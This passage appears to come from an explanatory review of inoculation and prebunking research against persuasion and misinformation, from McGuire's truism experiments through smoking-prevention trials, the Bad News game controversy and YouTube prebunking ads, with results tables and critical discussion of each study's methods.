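McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961. For the lesson, some students read an essay, with or without underlining, while others had to write one themselves. The attack came two days later. Students who received neither lesson nor attack had a mean belief of 12.62, and those who received only the attack had a mean of 6.64. The table gives Vinson's figures for students who received a lesson and then the attack.

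| How students received the lesson | Supportive defence | Refutational defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7.47 | 11.51 |
| Reading and underlining | 7.63 | 11.13 |
| Writing from an outline | 7.94 | 9.19 |
| Writing without an outline | 6.53 | 9.46 |
| Average | 7.39 | 10.32 |

Without a defence, the attack lowered mean belief by about six points. On average, the supportive defence prevented roughly an eighth of that loss and the refutational defence about three-fifths. Before the attack, however, mean belief was slightly higher with the supportive defence, at about 14.3 compared with 13.9. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. A teacher who checked only how sure students were at the end of the lesson would have chosen the less protective defence.

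Writing was a poor way to learn a defence. *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968) reports that students are not used to defending truisms, and that about half of those who wrote without an outline produced one defensive argument or none. In a later experiment, McGuire found that reading worked better than writing when the attack repeated the objections from the lesson, but writing worked better when the attack used new ones. His explanation was that students who have struggled to answer an objection later look for better answers, and find some that were not in the essay given to readers.

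### Threat, answers and unfamiliar objections

In McGuire's theory, a refutational defence has two parts. The first, threat, shows the person that the belief is open to attack, which gives them a reason to prepare. The second, which later researchers called refutational preemption, raises and answers particular objections, which gives the person arguments and some practice in using them. A supportive defence supplies arguments but no threat, so students treat it as obvious and take little in.

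If the protection came only from the second part, a lesson should protect only against the objections it answers. To test this, the experimenters refuted one pair of objections and attacked with another. In one experiment with a week between lesson and attack, belief fell from 13.23 to 5.73 without a lesson, but only to 8.70 among students who faced objections that their lesson had not mentioned. The lesson therefore prevented about 40 percent of the loss, and Vinson reports that students who faced the same objections their lesson had answered did not do significantly better. This protection against unmentioned objections is the most important finding in the series for defence against chatbots, because nobody can list in advance every argument that a chatbot might produce.

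McGuire's next experiment, with 168 students, showed no such protection. The attack lowered belief from 12.44 to 9.94 when students had no lesson, and to 9.96 when a refutational lesson had dealt with other objections. This time the attack immediately followed the lesson, and McGuire suggested that threatened believers need time to gather arguments. His later work was consistent with this, as resistance to unfamiliar objections was stronger two days after the lesson than immediately after it. In the 168-student experiment, adding a supportive essay to the refutational one kept belief at 11.47 against new objections, almost as high as the 11.87 against familiar ones, presumably because students had been given material they would otherwise have had to find.

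Some of the protection against new objections may also have come from a general reluctance to believe critics, which is closer to response bias than to discernment. In the one-week experiment, students rated the credibility of the attacking arguments on a scale with a maximum of 70. The average was 53.69 without a lesson, 45.20 when the lesson had refuted those arguments, and 46.52 when it had refuted different ones. Seeing two objections refuted apparently made students think less of objections in general. The evidence that they had also built up their own case is much weaker. They listed slightly more counterarguments, but chance could easily have produced the difference, and judges rated the quality at 3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.01. McGuire could not tell whether students had become more discerning or just more reluctant to believe critics, because he never tested whether inoculated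 students still gave way to a sound objection.

Other experiments tested threat more directly. When McGuire and Papageorgis warned students that an attack was coming, belief afterwards averaged 11.67 instead of 10.93. The whole gain came from students given the supportive defence, which otherwise contained no threat. In another experiment, high-threat lessons protected better than low-threat ones. Reassuring students that everyone agreed with them made a supportive defence less effective, but reassurance helped in one study that used refutational defences. McGuire guessed that reassurance hurts if it comes before the threat and helps if it comes after, although the order of the two kinds of defence had made no difference in his 168-student experiment.

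The defences faded at different speeds. The supportive defence gave little protection, and that was gone within two days. A refutational defence against the same objections had hardly weakened after two days, when belief was at 11.08, but was significantly weaker after seven. Protection against new objections first rose and then fell, as McGuire had predicted.

He also tried giving the lesson after the attack, and within a single session the timing made no significant difference. When the essay refuted the same objections the attack raised, students who read it first ended at 12.16 and those who read it afterwards at 12.31. These experiments support refuting objections but give no reason to do it in advance. The case for acting early depends more on the practical difficulty of reaching people after they have heard a claim.

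### A replication after sixty years

McGuire reported too few statistics for anyone to calculate the exact size of his effects. In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 Dutch students. They used the old penicillin essays (with "antibiotics" in the statement of the belief) and new ones on the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the lesson. Belief dropped by 1.40 points in the inoculated group, 2.40 in the group given a supportive essay and 2.22 in the control group.

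This replicates McGuire's main result, but the effect is smaller than those drops suggest. Fransen and colleagues first measured belief after the lesson, when the inoculated students were already slightly below the control group, at 12.91 compared with 13.13. After the attack, the inoculated students were at 11.51 and the control group was at 10.91. The inoculated students' belief dropped 0.82 points less, but they ended only 0.60 points higher because they had started lower. On education, starting lower accounted for almost half of the advantage. A lesson that introduces objections can create some of the doubt it is meant to prevent. On antibiotics, the inoculated group's drop was not significantly smaller than the control group's.

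Finding suitable truisms was difficult too. In a pilot test, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average of 13, and the researchers excluded 188 students from the main study for scoring below 10 on at least one of the two beliefs. Fransen and colleagues suspect that people now encounter so many conflicting opinions that few beliefs go unquestioned.

### Do contested beliefs behave the same way?

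McGuire doubted that all of his results would carry over to controversial beliefs. Someone with a controversial opinion already knows that others attack it, so she has a motive to absorb supporting arguments without a refutational essay to shock her into it. She might avoid the refutational essay because it reminds her how strong the other side is. If so, a supportive defence should work better for controversial beliefs than it did for beliefs about toothbrushing.

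Foster questioned whether the truisms had ever been as sheltered as McGuire thought. In a pilot study at a Canadian university, she asked psychology students to write arguments against truisms and more disputed statements, and they produced about as many against each. She concluded that McGuire had underestimated his students' ability to defend their beliefs. Her conclusion does not quite follow, because McGuire's students lacked answers to objections, and thinking of an objection to yearly check-ups is a different task from answering one.

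Albert Pryor and Thomas Steinfatt ran a more direct test in the 1970s. They argued that McGuire had taken his own analogy too literally, since a person who has had chickenpox can still benefit from a measles vaccine. They thought the particular attack had to be new to the person, even if the belief had already survived many others. They repeated McGuire's procedure with beliefs at three levels of initial agreement, and Vinson reports the results. For the most widely accepted beliefs, including some that McGuire had used, supportive and refutational defences both gave complete protection. Supportive defences also worked for moderately held beliefs. For weakly held beliefs, the supportive defence failed, but refuting the exact objections used in the attack still worked a week later.

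The advantage of refutation over support thus seems to depend on what people have already heard. Vinson tested this in 1978 with toothbrushing and found that only a quarter of the responses were at the top of the scale. He explained Pryor and Steinfatt's result by arguing that students had by then heard arguments on both sides, so they no longer needed a refutational essay to alert them.

Other researchers got results closer to McGuire's. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) applied the method to a controversial consumer issue and found that every kind of defence helped, with refutation again more effective than support. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, also reported success when people had to defend a disputed belief against their group. Inoculation seems to be able to work on contested beliefs, though it may do so for a different reason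 than the one McGuire gave.

McGuire's method is also harder to apply to divisive political issues. Nearly everyone in his samples already held the belief being defended, so a lesson only had to protect it. Audiences are split on immigration or taxes, so an essay that defends the opinion of one half also argues against the opinion of the other.

### What the pooled studies found

John Banas and Stephen Rains published the standard meta-analysis of this research in 2010, covering 54 cases. People who had received an inoculation message resisted later attacks better than people who had received nothing (d = 0.43) and better than people who had received a supportive message (d = 0.22). The average inoculated person resisted better than about two-thirds of those who had received nothing. Only about half of the studies compared inoculation with a supportive message, although McGuire's theory depends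 on that comparison. The meta-analysis could not include any of McGuire's own experiments because the necessary statistics were missing.

Two of the findings fit McGuire's theory badly. One is that Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat, which was supposed to motivate people to prepare. This might mean that the refutations produce most of the resistance and the threat adds little. It might also mean that almost any refutational message contains some threat, so the level of threat varied too little between studies for its effect to show. Some inoculation researchers have since argued that the usual questionnaires measured how frightened people felt, while the theory is about how motivated they are to defend a belief.

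The pooled data also did not match McGuire's prediction about timing. He expected protection to grow before it shrank, but it was equally strong immediately and after moderate delays, and had declined after two weeks. However, Banas and Rains found that lessons worked about as well against objections they had not covered as against those they had. This is encouraging for anyone who cannot predict an opponent's arguments, though the earlier doubt remains about whether people are learning to judge objections or just to dislike them.

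In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell credible from manipulative content. These lessons use McGuire's vocabulary, but most of them teach manipulation techniques and don't address the viewer's own opinions. Fransen and colleagues regard this as a departure from the theory, because McGuire's lessons always concerned the same topic as the attack and were meant to strengthen a belief about it. The 2010 and 2026 figures therefore measure different effects, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the other.

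### Election campaigns

In the 1980s, the communication researcher Michael Pfau moved inoculation research from the laboratory into election campaigns. He and Michael Burgoon interviewed more than 700 likely voters in South Dakota during the 1986 Senate race between the Republican James Abdnor and the Democrat Tom Daschle. Some of the voters read a message that raised a likely criticism of their preferred candidate and answered it. When they later read an attack on that candidate, it affected them less than it affected voters who had not read the message. In the 1988 presidential campaign, Pfau and other colleagues sent inoculation messages by direct mail and reported that the messages protected voters better than a rebuttal that arrived after the attack.

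These studies are more realistic than McGuire's, with real candidates, divided opinions and voters who had probably already seen plenty of advertising. But Fransen and colleagues point out that Pfau and Burgoon measured attitudes only after the attack. A message answering criticism of Daschle also promotes him. If it raised his supporters' opinion of him before the attack, their opinion would have been higher afterward too, even if the message added no resistance.

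The method also works for whichever campaign uses it. A candidate with a real scandal has an incentive to warn supporters that opponents will bring up a misleading story and to supply an answer, which would make those supporters more resistant to the truth.

### Inoculation against cigarettes

By the time Pfau went to South Dakota, other psychologists had been using the same idea for a decade to stop children from smoking. Richard Evans, at the University of Houston, believed that warnings about cancer in middle age did little for 12-year-olds, who mostly knew smoking was harmful but took it up anyway because of friends, parents and advertising. In the 1970s he showed seventh-grade pupils films in which children their own age met these pressures and resisted them. Over about ten weeks, pupils who saw the films were less likely to take up smoking than those in an untreated comparison group.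 The same was true of pupils whom the researchers had only questioned and tested repeatedly, so it is hard to credit the films.

Alfred McAlister and colleagues in California had high school students lead seventh-graders in role-plays. Pupils practised, for example, what to say if someone called them "chicken" for refusing a cigarette. They also learned replies to advertising. If an advertisement implied that liberated women smoke, they could answer that a woman hooked on tobacco is not really liberated. In results published in 1980, these pupils were about half as likely to start smoking as pupils at another junior high school.

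The study compared only two schools, so it can't establish that a few classroom sessions had the remarkable effect of halving the number of new smokers. Smoking spreads among friends, so a single popular group of smokers in one school, or a stricter head teacher in the other, could have produced a difference of that size, however many pupils the schools had.

The Hutchinson Smoking Prevention Project was designed to settle whether such school programs prevent smoking. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle randomly assigned 40 school districts in Washington State, half to a new program and half to their existing tobacco education. Assigning whole districts kept the two groups of pupils apart and spread local differences across both. The trial enrolled 8,388 third-graders. In the districts with the new program, trained teachers gave lessons from third grade to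 tenth, roughly from age 8 to 16, on recognising the pressures to smoke, refusing cigarettes and correcting exaggerated ideas of how many people smoke. The researchers traced 94 percent of the pupils until two years after high school.

Arthur Peterson and colleagues published the results in 2000. About a quarter of the students in each group smoked daily at the end of high school, and the groups did not differ significantly then or two years later. The usual explanations for a failed program are hard to apply, because teachers delivered the lessons largely as planned, few pupils dropped out of the study, and eight years of teaching left little time for the effects to fade between lessons. Other prevention researchers objected that one curriculum's failure does not show that every program of its type fails, and the control districts were also teaching something about tobacco. Both points are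 reasonable, but this trial still deserves much more weight than the two-school comparison that had encouraged people to try the approach.

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., reached far more children. The Los Angeles police and school district started it in 1983, and in its original form a uniformed officer taught 17 weekly lessons, usually to pupils in fifth or sixth grade. Fransen and colleagues quote a 1988 Justice Department description of the program as a way to "inoculate" children against negative peer pressure. In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues pooled eight evaluations of it. The effect size was 0.42 for what pupils knew about drugs but only 0.06 for whether they used them. Donald Lynam and colleagues followed up 1,002 young people in Kentucky ten years after they received either D.A.R.E. or their school's ordinary drug education. At age 20, the two groups did not differ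 in their use of cigarettes, alcohol or illegal drugs. D.A.R.E. has since replaced that curriculum.

These results may be only weak evidence against McGuire, because the school programs kept his metaphor and part of his method but changed nearly everything else. A pupil rehearsing an answer to "chicken", for example, still meets a weakened attack before a real one. But McGuire measured opinions within about a week of the lesson, while the schools measured habits years later. His attacks were essays full of factual claims, whereas a 13-year-old whose friends are all smoking may not hear an argument at all, and she can take a cigarette while still believing it is bad for her. McGuire warned in 1961 that it would be "risky" to generalise from his findings to other kinds of attack, and one of his examples was pressure from peers and friends.

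Pfau followed the original theory more closely in the early 1990s. He showed seventh-graders in South Dakota videos that raised and answered arguments for smoking, then tracked the students' attitudes. The protection appeared mainly among students with low self-esteem. A chatbot that argues with facts is more like McGuire's attacking essays than like a group of friends who smoke, so the failure of the school programs does not show that inoculation would fail against it. But some chatbots also act as companions, and users may go along with them for reasons that have little to do with their arguments.

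## The Bad News game and the dispute over what it improves

By the late 2010s, the public had become worried about false stories on social media, and some psychologists returned to McGuire's work for a way to prepare people for them. The best-known result is Bad News, a free browser game that researchers at the University of Cambridge and the Dutch media platform DROG launched in February 2018. More than a million people have played it.

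The player runs a fake news outlet. She starts as an anonymous account on an imitation of Twitter and spends about 15 minutes choosing what to post and how to respond to events. One meter counts her followers and another tracks her credibility. Both rise when she picks what a real producer of misinformation would pick. She loses ground if she behaves like a responsible journalist, but also if she lies too blatantly, and the game ends if her credibility reaches zero. Along the way she earns a badge for each of six techniques:

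- Impersonation: copying the account of a real person or organisation, for example with a slightly altered username.
- Emotion: writing to provoke fear, anger or empathy.
- Polarisation: aggravating existing quarrels between groups, such as the political left and right.
- Conspiracy: blaming events on a small and malicious elite.
- Discrediting: answering criticism by attacking the critic.
- Trolling: baiting people into a reaction.

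The list overlaps only partly with the seven devices Miller taught. Discrediting is close to name calling, but impersonation and trolling are things people do with social media accounts. A chatbot can argue politely with one person without using either.

### From topics to techniques

Most earlier inoculation researchers had written lessons about a single topic, such as climate change or conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. This issue-based prebunking stays close to McGuire's method because each lesson states a particular misleading claim and refutes it. But somebody has to foresee the claim, and a lesson about climate change does not help anyone with a rumour about kidnappers. A technique-based lesson covers tactics that many false claims share. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), who designed Bad News, hoped it would work as a "broad-spectrum vaccine" (*Fake news game confers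 psychological resistance against online misinformation*).

McGuire's students had sometimes resisted objections that their lesson never mentioned, which gave the designers of Bad News some reason for hope. But those students were defending a belief they already held, while a Bad News player has no particular belief to defend. When she sees an unfamiliar post, she has to notice a manipulation technique and conclude from it that the post is unreliable. That conclusion is justified only to the extent that posts using such techniques tend to be false.

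Roozenbeek and van der Linden also wanted players to learn by doing. They cited McGuire's suggestion that people who produce their own arguments might resist persuasion better than those who read someone else's, though his own experiments gave mixed results. Bad News players practise making misinformation, mostly by choosing between options, rather than writing refutations. This raises the worry that the game trains propagandists. Roozenbeek and van der Linden considered the risk extremely low, because the techniques are public knowledge and the game supplies none of the usual political or financial motives, but they did not test it.

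### The first two trials

For the first trial, Roozenbeek and van der Linden put a voluntary survey inside the game. They had announced the launch with a press release that called the game a fake news "vaccine", and news outlets including the BBC linked to it. Within three months they had 43,687 responses, including about 14,000 complete pairs from before and after play. Three-quarters of the players were men and 59 percent leaned left.

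Players rated the reliability of a few posts from 1 to 7 before and after the game. One false post, from an account imitating HBO, said a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. Two others, from invented news sites, claimed that rich bankers were manipulating the price of Bitcoin and that the mainstream media had told too many lies to be trusted. The average rating of these three posts fell from 2.61 to 2.06 (d = 0.52). Ratings of the two true posts, which mentioned Donald Trump's wish for a border wall and Britain's coming exit from the European Union, hardly changed. Roozenbeek and van der Linden concluded that players had become more alert to particular techniques and not just more sceptical.

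The study had no control group, because the researchers thought it wrong to turn half of the visitors away from a game meant for everyone. Some of the fall in ratings could therefore have come from seeing the same posts twice, or from players guessing what the researchers hoped for. The lack of a control group also weakens the finding that the most gullible players gained most. Players who had given the false posts above-average ratings lowered them by 1.06 points, compared with 0.19 for the rest. Some of that difference could have arisen without the game, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, and people who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to go down.

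Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) added a control group in *Good News about Bad News*. They randomly assigned 198 people recruited online to play either Bad News or Tetris for 15 minutes. Everyone rated 18 invented posts, three for each technique, before and after playing. The average rating fell by 0.45 points among Bad News players and 0.09 among Tetris players (d = 0.60). The effect was smallest for polarising posts, as it had been in the first trial.

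This trial dealt with repetition, but all 18 posts were false, so it couldn't distinguish better judgement from general distrust. That is the difference between lessons A and B in the earlier worked example. The same problem affects the trial's other result. Bad News players became more confident in their ratings, and Basol and colleagues stressed that this happened only among people who had revised their ratings in the right direction. But because every post was false, people who had simply grown more distrustful would also have counted as moving in the right direction, and extra confidence would make their mistakes about true news harder to correct.

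### The reanalysis

Participants in the Tetris trial had also rated three true posts, but the published paper did not mention them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), psychologists at the University of Southampton, included those ratings in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, which reanalysed data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation with almost the same rules.

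They used a form of signal detection analysis suited to rating scales. It treats each point on the seven-point scale in turn as the cut-off between "true" and "false", and plots the share of true items above the cut-off against the share of false ones. The area under the curve measures discrimination, and is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who rates every true item above every false one. A separate score for response bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more reluctance to believe anything. The table shows some of their results.

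| Group | People | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Response bias before | Response bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, launch survey | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, Tetris trial | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, same trial | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, long-term study, experiment 1 | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Bad News, long-term study, experiment 2 | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
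| Go Viral!, controlled trial | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control group, same trial | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In every row of the table that covers a game about misinformation, players became more reluctant to believe what they read. Their discrimination, or ability to tell true news from false, improved much less. The gain in discrimination for Go Viral! was statistically significant, but so was the gain in its control group.

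Discrimination did improve slightly in the launch survey, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the choice of true posts explains this. Almost everyone in 2018 knew about the wall and Brexit, and players gave those posts the highest possible rating 60 percent of the time. A short game was unlikely to make them doubt either. The true posts in the Tetris trial were more obscure (one reported that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low), and participants gave them the top rating only about 10 percent of the time. With those posts, belief in true news fell along with belief in false news.

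In these data, the evidence that the games increase distrust is convincing, but the evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Discrimination was slightly higher after play in most groups, and several groups were small. For Bad News players in the Tetris trial, the estimated improvement was d = 0.09 (95 percent range −0.11 to 0.29), which makes a large improvement unlikely but is quite compatible with a small one.

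### Replications and replies

The developers' side had already run into the problem with true news. In a supplement to the long-term study, Maertens (2020) reported that the average rating of true posts fell from 5.71 to 5.30 among 58 people who played Bad News. The supplement attributes the drop to the small number of true posts and to the way those posts interacted with testing people twice, and it cites a related study in which ratings of true news rose. The choice of posts does matter, since in one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, players became more distrustful when they rated one set of posts but not when they rated another. But if two or three true posts can decide the result, the favourable results are equally doubtful.

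In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report new data from four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. The teams each repeated the Tetris trial in their own way, using eight true posts instead of three, with 353 students in total. All four found that Bad News lowered belief in false posts, so the original finding is robust. But belief in true posts fell nearly as far (d = 0.51, versus 0.58 for false ones), and players did not get better at telling true posts from false ones. They even lost confidence in true posts they had correctly judged true before the game.

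This result is tentative. Graham and colleagues calculated that they had only about an even chance of detecting an effect confined to false posts. Also, three-quarters of the posts they used were false, and participants may have noticed and become warier. Tetris players also grew slightly more distrustful, which fits that explanation. Most news on real social media feeds is true, so the game might encourage less distrust there, but any distrust it did encourage would do more harm.

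The most favourable result from outside the original group came from India, where 1,002 adults recruited through universities became better at telling true headlines from false ones (d = 0.45). All of them saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order, and found no change in how well they told true from false. The sample was too small to detect a very small effect, and two of the three researchers had written the critical reanalysis. They also found no change in response bias, meaning the game did not make this group more distrustful, which does not fit the critics' account either.

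The developers' most practical response was to change the lesson. Roozenbeek told Graham and colleagues about experiments in which players finished the game and then did a feedback exercise designed to discourage them from becoming too sceptical. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results. In an experiment with 2,558 people, distrust rose about half as much among players who did the exercise as among those who only played the game (d = 0.16, compared with 0.35). Discrimination among those who did the exercise improved by a very small 0.06. In another experiment, with 882 players, discrimination improved by 0.19 and distrust fell slightly. These gains are small, but correcting people when they wrongly reject something true seems a sensible answer to the criticism.

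The developers replied with a signal detection meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden. It pooled 33 experiments and found better discrimination after both games and videos, with no increase in response bias. Pooling makes it easy to detect a small gain in discrimination that trials with 50 or 100 players would miss. The larger sample does not explain why the shift toward distrust disappeared, because that shift was obvious even in the small trials. The mix of studies may explain it, since the critics analysed only two games, while the meta-analysis also covered videos.

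Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the meta-analysis came from the same extended research group. If the group tends to write false posts with unusually obvious signs of manipulation, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind would not fix this. Stafford has no evidence of this flaw and says the meta-analysis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works. The games probably improve discrimination a little in tests like the developers' own, but by far less than the early figures for false posts suggested, and researchers elsewhere have mostly failed to find the improvement.

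### Adding a reminder about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether something is true, and it teaches nothing about manipulation. In the studies by Pennycook and colleagues described earlier, neither an accuracy prompt nor the video about emotional manipulation improved discernment on its own, but the two together did. Possibly the video gives people something to look for, while the prompt gets them to combine it with whatever else they know about the story. Someone who has only learned that manipulators use emotion may judge a story by its emotion alone.

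The psychologist Lisa Fazio led a "megastudy" that compared nine interventions against misinformation in a single experiment with more than 33,000 Americans. A wide variety of them improved discernment when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. Because the study used the same test for all nine, the choice of headlines can't explain why one did better than another, though it might explain differences between separate trials of Bad News.

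### Do techniques mark falsehood?

In the launch survey for Bad News, every false post used a manipulation technique and neither of the two true posts did, so a player could have got a perfect score by rejecting anything manipulative. Outside the survey, true claims can be manipulative too, as the Lees recognised.

In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Nohlen (2026), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested how persuasion techniques affect both true and false claims. A representative sample of 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change. Some statements used one of seven techniques: appeal to authority, the black-and-white fallacy (presenting only two options), sowing doubt, name-calling, bandwagon, loaded language and the thought-terminating cliché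 (a stock phrase that closes off discussion).

Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly because people agreed less with true statements. Name-calling and thought-terminating clichés lowered agreement with both true and false statements. Appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy were more dangerous because they raised agreement with false statements relative to true ones. The techniques influenced people with extreme views on climate change more than they influenced other people, which Nohlen had not expected.

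Contrary to what Miller assumed, many people, on this evidence, already react badly to name-calling without a lesson. Teaching them to distrust it may therefore add little protection and make them even less willing to believe a true claim that is rudely put. A lesson about appeals to authority would be more useful, but it needs care, because "most climate scientists agree" is an appeal to authority and also a fairly good reason to believe something. The experiment covers only one topic, and the same techniques might work differently on others.

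Guo and colleagues collected 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 fact-checking organisations had reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. The language model GPT-4o labelled the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers condensed the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30 percent. Distorted information was much more common than invented information. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabrication and appeals to fear, including in each of the 15 languages with the most claims.

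This is a much better basis for choosing what to teach than a researcher's own list. But the figures describe claims that fact-checkers had picked out, and they rated more than three-quarters of those claims false or misleading. A technique is a sign of falsehood only if it appears more often in false claims than in true ones. Suppose again that 40 of every 1,000 headlines are false, and that 65 percent of the false ones appeal to authority. If 65 percent of true headlines also do, noticing the appeal doesn't help a reader tell them apart. If only 30 percent of true headlines do, a reader who rejects every appeal to authority will reject 26 false headlines and 288 true ones. About 92 percent of the headlines that appeal to authority would then be true, even though the appeal is a real warning sign.

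### Teaching the techniques with a warning about them

Guo and colleagues therefore added their reminder that using a persuasive strategy does not make a claim false. They randomly assigned 749 American participants to five groups, which received the strategies and the reminder, the strategies alone, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt, or nothing. People who learned the strategies also read which ones tend to appear together, and practised on three claims with feedback. Everyone then rated 20 claims about recent events, of which seven were true and 13 were false. GPT-4o had written the false ones, which makes this trial more relevant to AI persuasion than the studies of Bad News, although participants read single claims rather than talking with a chatbot.

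The average gain in discernment was 0.23 points from the full briefing (p = .39) and 0.12 from the accuracy prompt. On unfamiliar topics, the gain from the full briefing was 0.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.03 to 0.80, while on familiar topics it was close to zero. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, and it makes sense because someone who knows the facts has less need to judge a claim by its style. Belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7 in all five groups.

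The briefing did not produce the distrust that critics found after Bad News, and it may have helped where people knew least. Two details make the second result less certain. Participants reported their familiarity with each topic only after the briefing, which could have affected their answers. Also, 85 percent of those assigned to learn the strategies finished the study, compared with 92 percent of the others, so the people who finished may have been unusually motivated.

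Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to two older language models and had them rate, as American adults, claims about events later than their training data. GPT-4o-mini rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones without a briefing, 1.61 points higher with the strategies, and 2.06 points higher with both the strategies and the reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones with the strategies alone. On claims for which it reported no factual basis, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.44 because its ratings of true claims fell while its ratings of false claims did not. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96.

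For that model, knowing the techniques was harmful unless it also got the reminder. It is less clear that people need the reminder, because participants who learned the strategies without it believed true claims as much as everyone else did.

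## Short prebunking videos on YouTube and Instagram

Bad News takes about 15 minutes, and people have to choose to play it. To reach people who were not looking for a lesson, psychologists at Cambridge and Bristol worked with Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies, on videos short enough to run as ads before other YouTube videos. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five of them in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. Each covers one technique: emotional language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating, or attacking the speaker instead of the argument.

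All five videos have the same three parts. The full-length video on emotional language (1 minute 48 seconds) begins by warning viewers that people online may try to manipulate them. It then explains the technique, in this case how words that provoke fear or outrage can mislead. It ends with harmless examples, the "weakened dose" in McGuire's analogy. In one example, a headline's "serious accident" is changed to "horrific accident". Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues later used this example in a memory quiz in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). The designers kept politics out of the examples and made them funny so that no viewer would feel accused. The video on incoherence, for instance, uses a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

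### In the laboratory

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested each video in its own experiment, with 5,416 Americans in total. Participants watched either the video or a clip about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version with similar content, and each participant saw one of the two, chosen at random. The table gives the effect sizes (d) for how much better people who watched the video distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones than people who watched the freezer burn clip.

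| Video | Recognising the technique | Trusting the post | Willingness to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Attacking the speaker | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The three smallest figures could be due to chance, but the rest are unlikely to be. When the researchers repeated the emotional-language experiment a year later with 1,068 people, all three effects were larger.

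Still, the effects on trust and sharing are at most half the size of the effect on recognition. The trust column also doesn't show whether viewers got better at telling true from false, because many of the manipulative posts made no checkable claim. When Pennycook and colleagues tested true and false headlines, a video about emotional manipulation did not by itself help viewers tell them apart.

### The YouTube experiment

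For the field test, the researchers ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube advertisements aimed at American adults who had recently watched something about politics or news. Over 15 days, YouTube showed the skippable advertisements to about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Those views cost about five cents each, for a total of roughly $48,000.

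Within a day, YouTube asked a random 30 percent of these viewers one multiple-choice question. About 4 percent of them answered, giving 11,432 responses. Another 11,200 users who had not seen a video answered the same questions. One question quoted a headline that presented a forced choice between better education and tackling street crime, and asked which technique, if any, it contained.

Viewers named the right technique about 5 percent more often than the control group. The standardised difference between the two proportions (h) was 0.09, which corresponds to at most 4.5 percentage points and is just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) later reported the experiment's gain as 5 to 10 percent. The upper figure fits the headline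 about education and crime, which had the largest gain of the six. The video made no detectable difference on a headline about an airline's "SO heartwarming" treatment of its passengers.

Even the 5 percent may be somewhat too high. People in the treated group had let a lesson about manipulation run for half a minute when they could have skipped it. The control group was similar in age, sex and viewing habits but had not been selected for interest in this way. All six headlines also used one of the two techniques, so viewers who had only become more suspicious would have scored better too. The studies of Bad News had the same ambiguity.

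The quiz did not ask whether people believed the headline or would share it, and nobody checked how they voted. Roozenbeek and colleagues say they could not study what people watched afterward because YouTube does not make that data public. This is odd, because Google owns YouTube and a Google employee co-authored the study.

### What people go on to share

Several of the same researchers tried to measure behaviour on Twitter, using a 30-second version of the emotional-language video. For two campaigns in 2021 and 2022, they listed 967,640 accounts that followed users who had posted misinformation. They paid to show the video to half of these accounts and a video about how children learn to the other half. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the smaller campaign, 0.47 percent of posts with links led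 to unreliable sites in both groups.

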